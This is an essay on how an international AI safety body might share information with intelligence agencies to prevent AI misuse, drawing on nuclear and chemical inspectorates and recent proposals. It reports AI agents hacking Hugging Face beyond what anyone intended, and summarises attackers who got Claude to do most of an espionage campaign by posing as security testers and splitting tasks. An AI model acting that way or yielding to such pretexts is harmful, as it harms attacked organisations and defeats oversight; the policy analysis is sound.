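# How an International AI Safety Body Could Work with National Intelligence Agencies to Prevent AI Misuse

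## What an international AI body and intelligence agencies each bring

An international AI body is an intergovernmental organisation, existing or proposed, with a mandate to assess or prevent dangers from artificial intelligence. Intelligence agencies collect information in secret for national governments. The two would share information with each other to help governments and companies stop people from using AI to do serious harm. As of December 2026, no international AI body has the power to inspect anything, so most of the evidence on how such cooperation might work comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, two older organisations that have long dealt with intelligence from their member states.

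The United Nations has the nearest equivalents in AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which writes annual reports and shorter briefs on AI outside the military domain, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The UN also has a recurring meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member states took part in its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Neither the panel nor the dialogue has inspectors. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight, Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

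Two months earlier, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had urged UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign the call (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a body without those two countries could inspect few of the important sites.

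### What counts as misuse

AI misuse occurs when people deliberately use an AI system to cause serious harm. Cyberattacks are the most familiar example. In late November 2026, attackers struck the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. While the investigation was still under way, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

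A rarer and more serious case would be a person with little laboratory training asking a model how to obtain, grow and handle a dangerous pathogen for use as a weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice do this. It is still unclear how far practical obstacles, such as getting and working with the materials, would stop such a person. In an influence campaign, the operators use a model to write posts and comments by invented people to sway an election or opinion about a war. Experiments have found that AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text, though at the start of 2026 the documented use of AI for manipulation was not yet widespread.

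A state's breach of an AI agreement is separate from the misuse of AI. If governments agreed to declare every training run above a certain size, one that secretly trained a model above that size would be in breach even if nobody ever used the model to hurt anyone. But a criminal gang that uses a public model to break into a hospital's computers may not put any state in breach.

Loss of control differs from both because the AI system acts in ways nobody directing it intended. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the online platform Hugging Face during a test OpenAI had started. Global Issues reported that the UN's scientific panel counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in the period it examined. The harm resembled that of an ordinary cyberattack, but there was no human attacker for an intelligence agency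 to find.

These distinctions affect who has a reason to cooperate. Almost every government would like to stop a criminal gang, but when a state's own hackers or propagandists misuse AI, the agency that knows most about the operation may work for the government that ordered it.

They also affect how well the nuclear comparison holds. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases the case for an international agency modelled on the IAEA partly on the physical scale of frontier training, which needs huge, visible data centres and chips from very few suppliers. These features are a good reason to think inspectors could check a promise about training, but a much weaker reason to think they could find misuse, since someone misusing a finished model may need only an account or a copy of a model that anyone can download.

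### What an intelligence agency does

An intelligence agency collects information that others want to keep hidden, interprets it and reports to its own government. Its officers recruit human sources, who pass on what they know from inside a foreign ministry, a company or an armed group. Others intercept communications, from radio signals to email. Satellites photograph sites and detect heat or radio emissions. In cyber operations, specialists break into computers to copy data and sometimes to disrupt it. Large states divide this work between agencies. In the United States, the Central Intelligence Agency runs human sources and the National Security Agency intercepts communications; MI6 and GCHQ have roughly the same division in Britain. Analysts combine the information into an assessment, which is usually a judgement of likelihood and seldom proof.

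Police also investigate secretly at times, but they do so to bring a case to court, where the accused can contest the evidence. Intelligence officers mostly inform the decisions of ministers, diplomats and military commanders, and may prefer to leave a suspect alone if a trial would expose their source. A regulator has legal authority over the companies it supervises. It can demand their documents openly, and they can appeal its decisions. An agency spying abroad has no authority over its targets and commonly breaks the law of the country where it operates. These categories overlap. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation, for example, is both a police force and a domestic intelligence service.

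An intelligence agency serves the government that pays for it. Ministers or a president set its priorities and read its reports, and national law defines what it may do. It has no duty to an international organisation unless its own government accepts one. Any international body therefore depends on the intelligence that member states choose to share, as the IAEA and the OPCW do.

One part of this apparatus, known as national technical means, has had a recognised place in arms control for half a century. The term covers a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensors used to check on other states, but not human spies. The United States and the Soviet Union used it in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which each agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means. The treaty created no international inspectorate, so each side watched the other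 and drew its own conclusions. This can work between two powers with comparable satellites, but a country without satellites has to rely on what others tell it.

### Verification and the two inspectorates

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps to an agreement. Inspectors can find and report a discrepancy, but other governments then have to decide what to do. A UN document in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a guide for a student conference, therefore overstates what verification can do when it describes it as the process by which the OPCW "ensures" that states comply.

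The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, came into force in 1957, and the agency now has about 180 member states. The agency's best-known task grew out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons accept checks on their nuclear material. The IAEA carries out these checks through a system of declarations, inspections and analysis called safeguards. A few hundred inspectors compare a state's accounts with the material present, install seals and cameras, and take samples.

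A 35-member Board of Governors oversees the work and can report to the UN Security Council any state that breaks its obligations. The General Conference of all members elects some of the governors (including eleven in September 2025, according to the IAEA), and the outgoing Board designates the others. The Board's membership has been contentious since before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the Board's growth from 23 seats to 35 and counts 12 member states that, as of September 2026, belonged to none of the regional groups from which governors must come. Those states are subject to the Board's decisions but cannot get a seat unless a group admits them.

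The OPCW began work in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, and now has 193 member states. They elect an Executive Council of 41 members for two-year terms, with a set number of seats for each region. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council*, matters of substance require a two-thirds majority, although members usually look for consensus, and stopping a challenge inspection requires three-quarters. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another state's request.

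OPCW inspectors visit military sites where states store or destroy chemical weapons, and also ordinary chemical plants. The plant visits make the OPCW the closer model for AI in one respect, because private companies own most of the sites an AI inspector would want to see. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025 and had completed 154 of them, in 37 countries, by early October, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

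OPCW inspectors may normally serve for no more than seven years. In the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the Director-General complained that this limit makes it hard to keep the right mix of skills. In late 2024, the member states allowed the organisation to rehire former inspectors. Inspectors' access can also depend on visas, even though every member has accepted their right of access. By the end of May 2025, 144 member states had issued or promised the two-year visas that the Convention calls for, or required no visa of inspectors travelling on UN papers. Another 29 gave visas for a year or less, and 20 had sent no answer or an incomplete one.

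### What each side lacks

An inspectorate has standing that no intelligence agency can match, because the state under inspection has usually agreed to the rules in advance, the inspectors come from many countries, and they report to a board that includes rival powers. But it has no way of its own to discover what a state has carefully hidden. The IAEA explains in *Information collection and evaluation* that the great majority of the information it uses for safeguards comes from the inspected states themselves. Its staff check those declarations against one another and against what inspectors see. This method works well for declared factories but poorly for undeclared ones.

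The OPCW's staff are even more constrained. In October 2025, the Director-General reminded the Executive Council that under the Convention, staff cannot start an investigation of alleged chemical weapons use unless a member state asks for one. An AI body on that model could have convincing evidence of misuse and still have to wait for a government to formally request an investigation.

Intelligence agencies have the opposite problem. They may know about the hidden site, but a rival government has good reasons to doubt them. They often cannot show their evidence without revealing its source, they work for a government with its own interests, and they have been wrong before. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented American intelligence on Iraqi weapons to the Security Council. France, Russia and China were not persuaded, and after the invasion American-led search teams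 found none of the stockpiles he had described.

An international body can add credibility to the secret information that agencies supply, but it can lose that credibility if it relies on what they volunteer. It will tend to look hardest at the adversaries of the states with the best satellites and the most spies, even if every tip is accurate, because the agencies choose which tips to send. An inspectorate can reduce this dependence by gathering its own information. The IAEA, for example, now routinely uses commercial satellite images to check declarations and plan visits. An AI body might use images of data centres or public records of electricity use, but neither would show much about what people do with a model.

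### Four flows of information

Cooperation can mean information moving along any of four routes, and a government might accept one while refusing another.

Tips to the body are the route with the longest record. A government tells the inspectorate about a site, a purchase or a person that deserves attention. The IAEA uses the term "third-party information" for information about a state that comes from another state or an organisation. It is provided voluntarily, and the IAEA says it makes up "a very small part" of the information it has. Staff first validate it, then compare it with everything else in their files and raise any remaining questions with the state concerned. A tip gives the inspectorate a reason to look, but its conclusion has to rest on more than the tip. Even so, learning of one undeclared location can matter more than a year of routine accounts.

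Inspectors from the body might also ask governments for information, such as whether they have images of a building on certain dates or can link a cyberattack to a known group. A request reveals what the inspectors suspect and how little they know, and governments don't have to answer quickly. The OPCW's dealings with Russia in 2025 show how slow a reply can be, although they concerned ordinary diplomatic questions and, as far as is publicly known, no intelligence. On 7 July Russia asked for assistance over allegations of chemical weapons use in Ukraine. OPCW staff put questions to Russian diplomats on 18 July and sent them in writing three days later. Russia replied on 17 September, the OPCW's Director-General told the Council. Someone misusing an AI system could finish an attack and delete the account in far less time.

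An international body's inspectors can report their findings to governments. The OPCW has made three technical visits to Ukraine, and its teams verified that CS, a tear gas that the Convention bans as a method of warfare, was present on the battlefield. At Ukraine's request, the organisation sent the reports to all its members and published them. Findings that rest on secret intelligence are harder to share, because under originator control the service that supplied the intelligence keeps a veto over who else may see it. Some members may therefore receive a finding in full and others only in outline. The service also has an interest in the finding, because an inspector's visit is one of the few independent tests of whether its source told the truth.

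Warnings to companies have the weakest precedent in the older fields, where inspectorates deal mainly with governments and reach private plants through the host state. For AI misuse, warning companies may matter most, because the company that runs a model can close an account, examine its records or tighten a safeguard within hours, while a government would first have to contact the company. Belfield expects that AI companies may in time need help from their own state's intelligence and security agencies to protect their models from theft by foreign governments. Agencies in several countries already have such contacts with companies at home. An international body could extend such contacts to a company whose own government has no close intelligence partners, if the agency holding the information agreed. A useful warning would have to include something the company could search for, such as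 an account name or a distinctive series of requests, but those details are the most likely to reveal how the agency found out.

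## Channels that already link AI institutes, companies and intelligence services

AI companies, government testing institutes and intelligence agencies already exchange information about misuse. Most of the publicly known exchanges take place within one country or between close allies, and companies usually take part voluntarily.

### Britain

In Britain the main civilian link is the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. It is part of the science ministry. It has no legal power to demand access to models, so its staff depend on companies to provide it, often before a release, and tell them what they find. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and gave it a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. They also wanted it to work more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory and with the National Cyber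 Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend against hackers.

In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre within the agency. Experts from the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Crime Agency contribute to it (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth" where departments might otherwise offer competing views.

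The institute's testers know what a model can help a novice or a hacker do, and MI5's officers have some knowledge of who is trying to misuse AI. McCallum said they had caught terrorists looking to AI for help with reconnaissance and methods of attack. The misuse that worried him most, AI-assisted biological weapons, had not yet happened. The centre serves British officials, so a foreign government or an international body would see its assessments only if Britain chose to share them.

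MI6 has its own contacts with the companies. Its chief, Blaise Metreweli, said in December 2026 that the service was "with the labs" and took part in debates about safety (Associated Press, *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead*, 2026). She said it was tracking the risk that rogue actors would use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons or to attack national infrastructure. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reports that MI6 also works with American partners and industry. Metreweli said in the same speech that the AI Security Institute accounted for 0.004% of the world's AI spending.

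### The United States

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, and its testing agreements with companies are also voluntary. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary told CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations of models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and to coordinate with the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. In unclassified work, CAISI's staff can ask a model about published virology, but a test based on what spies have learned about a foreign weapons programme, such as the step its scientists are stuck on, requires people with security clearances and secure computers.

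The US Energy Department has found one way to use classified knowledge in a company's safeguards without showing the secrets to its engineers. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, examined Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. It then drew up a list of signs that a conversation was heading towards weapons work, and kept the list's classification low enough for Anthropic's engineers to read. Anthropic used the list to build a filter, which it described in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025).

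Other contacts have been improvised. In April 2026, the heads of banks met urgently with the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary 30-day government review of frontier models before release.

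Ten days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards). It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman blames the episode on missing procedures, complicated law and obstacles to sharing information, which left the two sides without an agreed set of facts. Hersman, now at the research organisation GovAI, formerly directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction.

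### What companies find and whom they tell

A company that runs a model on its own computers is usually the first to see someone misuse it, because every request passes through the company's systems. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts linked to state-backed hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Several companies have since regularly published threat reports that describe who misused a model, how, and what the company did about it, though each company decides what to include.

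*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, is one of the most detailed of these reports. In mid-September, Anthropic's staff noticed and investigated suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. The users had told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing a client's defences, and had split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

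Over the next ten days Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, which it could do without anyone's permission because a company can enforce its own terms of use. It also notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate and passed information to unnamed authorities. On 13 November, about two months after the first signs, Anthropic published a report on the campaign, attributing it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

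Anthropic mentioned no international body, and none had a mandate to receive its evidence, check the attribution or warn the other countries involved. A government whose companies were targeted had to learn of the campaign from Anthropic, a victim or an ally, or wait for the report. Some security researchers complained that the report lacked technical details, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that defenders could have used to search their own networks. Outsiders also had little evidence with which to test the claim about China.

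Companies can report only what they notice. On the day of McCallum's announcement, OpenAI told British MPs that more incidents of AI systems acting out of control might come to light, as Constantin reported. Developers also see very little of what people do with models that anyone can download and run. Lin (2026), in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*, reports that the Chinese company Alibaba counted more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months.

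Outside reviewers can check some of a company's work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings without the company's approval, Lin reported, but Anthropic can make it withhold some kinds of information, including customer data. Much of the evidence of misuse would be in that data. Such a review is therefore better at showing whether a company's safeguards are sound than who has tried to get around them.

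Companies also exchange information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that several large developers founded in 2023. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses in safeguards and worrying abilities in their models. The agreement is voluntary and binds only the firms that signed it.

### Allies

Government AI institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members include Britain, the United States, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission, but not China. They compare testing methods and have run joint exercises, such as putting the same questions to a model in different languages. The network is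 not based on a treaty, and nothing in its published work suggests that it handles classified material. To handle such material, its members would need security clearances that all of them recognised and a secure system for exchanging documents.

The British and American institutes have a closer relationship. They signed an agreement in April 2024 to work together on testing, and later that year they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with both companies' consent.

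The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, have shared secrets for decades. On 22 June 2026 the heads of six of their cyber security agencies, two of them American, warned business leaders in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models would transform hacking within months. Their advice, which the agencies acknowledged was not new, was to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace software that no longer receives updates, control who has access and rehearse for a break-in.

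Five of the six agencies that issued the advice belong to organisations that also intercept foreign communications, so their staff have colleagues who watch the attackers. But the public statement didn't name an attacker or a model, or create a new way to report incidents. It shows that five governments agree about the danger, but outsiders can't tell how much intelligence on AI misuse they share in private.

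The American agencies were more specific on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory accusing AI companies based in China of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which can transfer some of the original model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. A public advisory reaches every company that might be a target, including those with no security-cleared staff, but the accused companies can read it too.

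### Rivals

The United States announced in the same month that it would hold a regular dialogue on AI with China and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel rests on a political understanding between the two governments, and how much it helps against misuse will depend on what they are willing to call an incident. Either government might tell the other that a criminal gang was using an AI system to attack hospitals from its territory, but would not have much reason to report an operation by its own hackers. By Anthropic's account, the campaign it disclosed was an operation of this second kind. Other countries would learn only what the United States or China chose to tell them.

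Britain has no such arrangement with China, but Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, has asked for one. In a speech in Doha on 5 December 2026, she called for the two countries to agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, and the testing and evaluation of models, Lin reported. She also wanted both sides to accept that humans must stay in control. She said that China posed a challenge to British security but also had "a valuable voice" in managing the risks. MI6 has long kept up private contacts with hostile states, but a public request like this from a spy chief was unusual. Earlier in the speech, Metreweli said she had seen the benefit of "quiet channels" for hearing from adversaries and dealing with them (Metreweli, 2026, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*).

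Metreweli also asked AI developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release, give defenders priority when a model is good at attacking, and keep a person at the point of decision as systems gain autonomy. "Released models cannot be recalled," she said. The case for early testing is strongest for models that people can download, because anyone with a copy can keep using it after the developer issues a corrected version.

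Testing before release may find a weakness while the developer can still fix it, and a hotline lets officials compare what they know during an attack. Britain and China currently share neither. *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (Europeans TODAY, 2026) notes that Metreweli, the MI6 chief, announced no agreement or timetable. The AI safety declaration that both countries backed at Bletchley Park in 2023 did not create a hotline either. Britain plans to seek a wider agreement in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

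### Wider groups

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to alert one another to serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

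Under the Paris Call, a company could warn a foreign government directly, which few of the other arrangements provide for. If the Call had existed in September 2025, Anthropic might have used it to alert France or Canada to the spying campaign within days. But a signatory could also have waited two months without missing any deadline, and a warning to the six governments would not have reached victims elsewhere.

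The UN's scientific panel draws its members most widely but has the least access to secret information. Its 40 members serve as individual experts. The General Assembly asked them to assess existing research, without prescribing policy, and present their findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They can't compel companies to hand over records or governments to share intelligence.

The panel's experts come from rival countries, so an intelligence agency that gave it secret evidence would have to assume that its adversaries would see it. The panel would also have trouble using that evidence, because its authority comes from showing its reasoning and it could not show readers the evidence behind it. An agency can still help by publishing a declassified assessment, which the experts can weigh alongside academic papers and company reports. That might improve an annual report, but it would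 come too late to stop an attack in progress.

### The proposed fusion center

Hersman's proposal for an AI Threat Fusion Center in the United States, published in July, starts from the June dispute over Mythos. In intelligence work, "fusion" means combining information from different sources into one assessment. Staff from government and the AI companies would share classified and commercially sensitive information at the center every day. She would begin with biological weapons because biological attacks are rare and industry and government have no established way of exchanging information about them, whereas the channels for sharing unclassified information about cyberattacks, which are common, are already fairly well developed.

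The center would tell companies what real adversaries are trying to do, so that they could design safeguards against those threats instead of guessing. In return, the companies would report suspicious patterns of behaviour, dangerous requests and the model's answers, signs that foreign actors were targeting them, and the results of their own tests. The center would also test models using classified knowledge, which CAISI's unclassified evaluations leave out, and would pass on warnings in a crisis.

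Legal barriers to sharing information are one reason a new institution might help. Export controls restrict the sharing of information that could help someone build a weapon. A company that discovers its model can give such help may risk civil penalties or prosecution if it sends the details to the wrong recipient, so saying nothing is safer. Competition law can also deter companies from pooling information. Hersman wants clear rules about who may receive which information, and legal protection for companies that report in good faith, though she accepts that some of the export rules may need new legislation.

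She would also bar the center from collecting foreign intelligence or taking part in domestic law enforcement. Officials could not use what companies shared to punish them through regulation or the courts, and companies would not hand over proprietary information or logs that identify users. Her model is the National Counterterrorism Center, where American agencies combine what they know about terrorism under legal rules that protect information about Americans.

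These limits would make companies more willing to take part, but they would slow the response to an urgent case. Suppose a company reports a series of requests that looks like an attempt to grow a dangerous pathogen. Without the user's identity, the center could recognise the pattern and warn other companies, but it could not find the user. Police would still need a lawful way to get the name from the company. The proposal leaves open how the center would hand over such a case while staying separate from law enforcement, and companies would want to know that before reporting anything.

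Staffing is another difficulty. Hersman expects security clearances for company employees to remain slow and limited to American citizens, while many people at the frontier companies are not American. She proposes a small group of cleared experts, with one-time briefings for others in the most sensitive areas. Other employees would get "tear line" reports, versions written at a lower level of secrecy so that they can be shared more widely. The nuclear agency took this approach with its list of warning signs.

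A center like this would probably have helped in June 2026, because officials and Anthropic could have examined the same evidence about the jailbreak together before anyone ordered a withdrawal. They might still have disagreed about how much risk to accept.

The center would have much less reach abroad. Hersman thinks a fully joint international center would be too complex and take too long to negotiate, and prefers to build on existing ties, first between CAISI and the British institute and later perhaps across the Five Eyes. A Chinese developer would have little reason to report its own model's dangers to an American intelligence center. If the center accused China of misusing AI, Beijing would treat the accusation as coming from Washington. The center would also be a poor place to report misuse by an American agency.

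Under originator control, countries outside this circle would depend on what the United States decided to release. Hersman thinks most other states already know much less than the United States and Britain, and expects the gap to grow because few foreigners have access to the frontier models. An international AI body would have to recruit many of its staff from those other states, and under present rules few of those recruits could get an American security clearance.

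## Proposed arrangements for an international AI body

Hersman's center would serve the United States and perhaps a few allies. Other researchers have designed institutions for a wider membership. Four of these designs, all from 2024 or 2025, differ sharply in how they would handle secret information. No government has adopted any of them.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. Belfield's International AI Agency would set standards for frontier models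 and inspect the data centres where companies train them. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a small defensive partnership that would grow out of the British and American testing institutes. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes a treaty that every state could join.

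| Design | Who collects | Who receives | Who judges | Who decides | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | National intelligence services, inspectors, whistleblowers | The body, which passes everything to the US and China | The body's analysts, and separate American and Chinese teams | The US and China, each with a veto | Other members, from most decisions and much of the information |
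| Belfield | Companies, national regulators, the agency's auditors | National institutes and the agency | The agency | States that export advanced chips | Probably China |
| Zelikow and colleagues | Allied institutes, companies and security agencies | The coalition's threat assessors | The same assessors | Each member's government | Every country outside the coalition |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | The agency and national licensing bodies | The agency and a scientific commission | The agency, the commission and an adjudicator | A council of states | No state, but intelligence services have no role |

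### How the draft treaty would gather intelligence

Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need prior approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building. A Coalition Technical Body would hold the records and coordinate inspections. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee the Technical Body and could veto its decisions.

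These rules would fail if a government could hide chips or training runs for long, so Article X makes members' intelligence services a main source of information. The services would monitor other members much as they do now and send reports to an Information Consolidation division inside the technical body. The division would also receive members' official declarations, and its analysis could prompt the Council to consider an inspection.

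Members would not have to spy, but under Article IV, a member that discovers an oversized training run must report it to the body, even if it learned of the run through its own monitoring. This duty may apply only to runs on the member's own territory, since the member must also halt them, but the wording is broader.

Members would also promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means, and not to hide forbidden activity from them. The promise comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but Scher and colleagues extend "national technical means" to include cyber operations. It is less clear what counts as interference with cyber operations than with satellites. A company that finds a foreign agency inside its computers will normally throw the intruder out, and a rival might call that a breach. The draft protects only monitoring that accords with international law, and governments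 disagree about which cyber operations do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes a related trade-off, in which better security for AI models could make it harder for foreign services to verify an agreement by breaking into computers.

Employees of a secret project may know things that satellite images cannot show. Members would have to protect employees, officials, suppliers and others who report violations in good faith, as well as relatives and close associates at risk. Employers could not dismiss them or hold them to confidentiality agreements, governments could not prosecute them, and members would offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear safeguards system has no such protection. They also raise the idea of paying informants, but fear that governments would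 see it as paying their citizens to defect.

### The clause on unfiltered information

Under Article X, the United States and China would also each run an independent verification effort using their own intelligence services. The technical body would give both countries everything it received or produced and, in the words of the draft, would "not filter or withhold information."

This clause has a serious argument in its favor. Neither government would base its security on conclusions it could not check, or trust a body that might be telling its rival more. Giving both governments all the body's information removes that suspicion, but makes it risky for anyone else to share secrets with the body.

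Suppose South Korea's intelligence service learns from an engineer that a Chinese company has hidden several thousand chips in an old aluminium smelter. If the service tells the body, the body has to tell Beijing. Chinese officials could then have the chips moved and start looking for the engineer. They could also block an inspection, because the Council approves inspections by consensus and China sits on it. South Korea would do better to tell only the United States, under originator control, and let American officials decide how to raise the matter. An intelligence service with close ties to China would have the same reason to tell only Beijing about an American site. In either case the body would learn of the site late, if at all.

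A country close to neither the United States nor China would have nobody safer than the body to tell. Its intelligence service might still send the body customs records, commercial satellite images or sanitised intelligence, which has had details that could reveal its source or method removed. It could also report people whom both powers wanted to stop, such as smugglers supplying chips to a terrorist group. But the service would be unwise to send anything that came from a human source in either country, or that showed how well it could read either government's messages.

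The United States and China would probably be just as cautious, because whatever the CIA or Chinese intelligence gave the division would go to the other government. Each would keep its best material for its own assessment and send the body only what it was ready to show its rival. The division might end up with many declarations and inspection reports but little secret intelligence.

Scher and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. In their notes on Article IX, on restricted research, they suggest the third-party rule (also called originator control) as a model for protecting sensitive information. In their notes on Article X, they say the division must assure intelligence services that the risk to their methods is minimal. It is hard to see how the division could give that assurance while withholding nothing from two of the world's largest intelligence powers.

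One remedy would be for the body to withhold secret material from other members unless the supplier consents to its release. The United States and China would then wonder what the body was keeping from them. Even telling them only that a restricted report existed might warn a guilty government.

Whistleblowers would face a similar risk. The body would have to protect their identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary, yet it would also have to pass on all the information it received. The draft has no rule on which duty comes first. It allows anonymous reporting, but a report could still identify its source if only a few people could have known the details. Whistleblowers could also go directly to a member government. A Chinese engineer, for example, might be safer telling a government that could keep the name to itself.

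An intelligence service would also have to consider that reporting a suspected site in a neighbouring country could give both powers a reason to attack the site. Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage it with a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb it. The Council would review the action but would not have to approve it first.

### What other members would get

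Members would also have unequal control over the body. A French company planning a training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at its data centre, and either could refuse. American and Chinese companies would need the same two approvals, so the United States and China could block each other's training runs, but France could not block those of either country.

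American and Chinese staff would also interview AI researchers in other countries and work as auditors inside high-risk organisations. Reports from this work would go to the Council. The Council would decide which other members, if any, could join its discussions and see the sensitive information needed for them. Every member would have a representative in the division that defines restricted research, but the Council could amend the treaty without the other members' votes.

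Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting existing power. They argue that no agreement could work without the United States and China, and that a small Council could respond faster. They would let the Council grow and leave its membership to negotiation. Other states would have reasons to join, including continued access to AI chips. The Council's members would also fund the regular budget.

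These are good reasons to give the two powers a large role, but other governments may still not accept the verdicts. A country told to shut down an AI project because of secret evidence would have to trust two competitors that had seen the evidence and might gain from the closure.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They outline gradual steps towards the agreement, starting with joint declarations, followed by secure lines between senior American and Chinese officials. The incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps.

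### Designs without a formal role for intelligence

Belfield's agency would depend mostly on information from the companies and states it checked. It would begin with unintrusive methods, such as comparing what companies publish with what they have promised. Later it could monitor data centres remotely. Belfield describes how national auditors could do this by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer might mean that a chip was busy with an undeclared training run, though the auditor would not see what it was computing. Visits to data centres would come last. Belfield notes that the IAEA agreed its model inspection rules only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

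The agency would rely mainly on export controls for enforcement, which would not require secret intelligence. States that make advanced chips would refuse to export them to any country whose rules the agency had not certified. They could do this because a few countries, including the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, dominate the supply. Belfield acknowledges that these controls would encourage smuggling, and that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent them. If smugglers supplied a hidden site, the agency would probably learn of it only if a government chose to tell it. Belfield mentions national technical means only as part of Cold War history.

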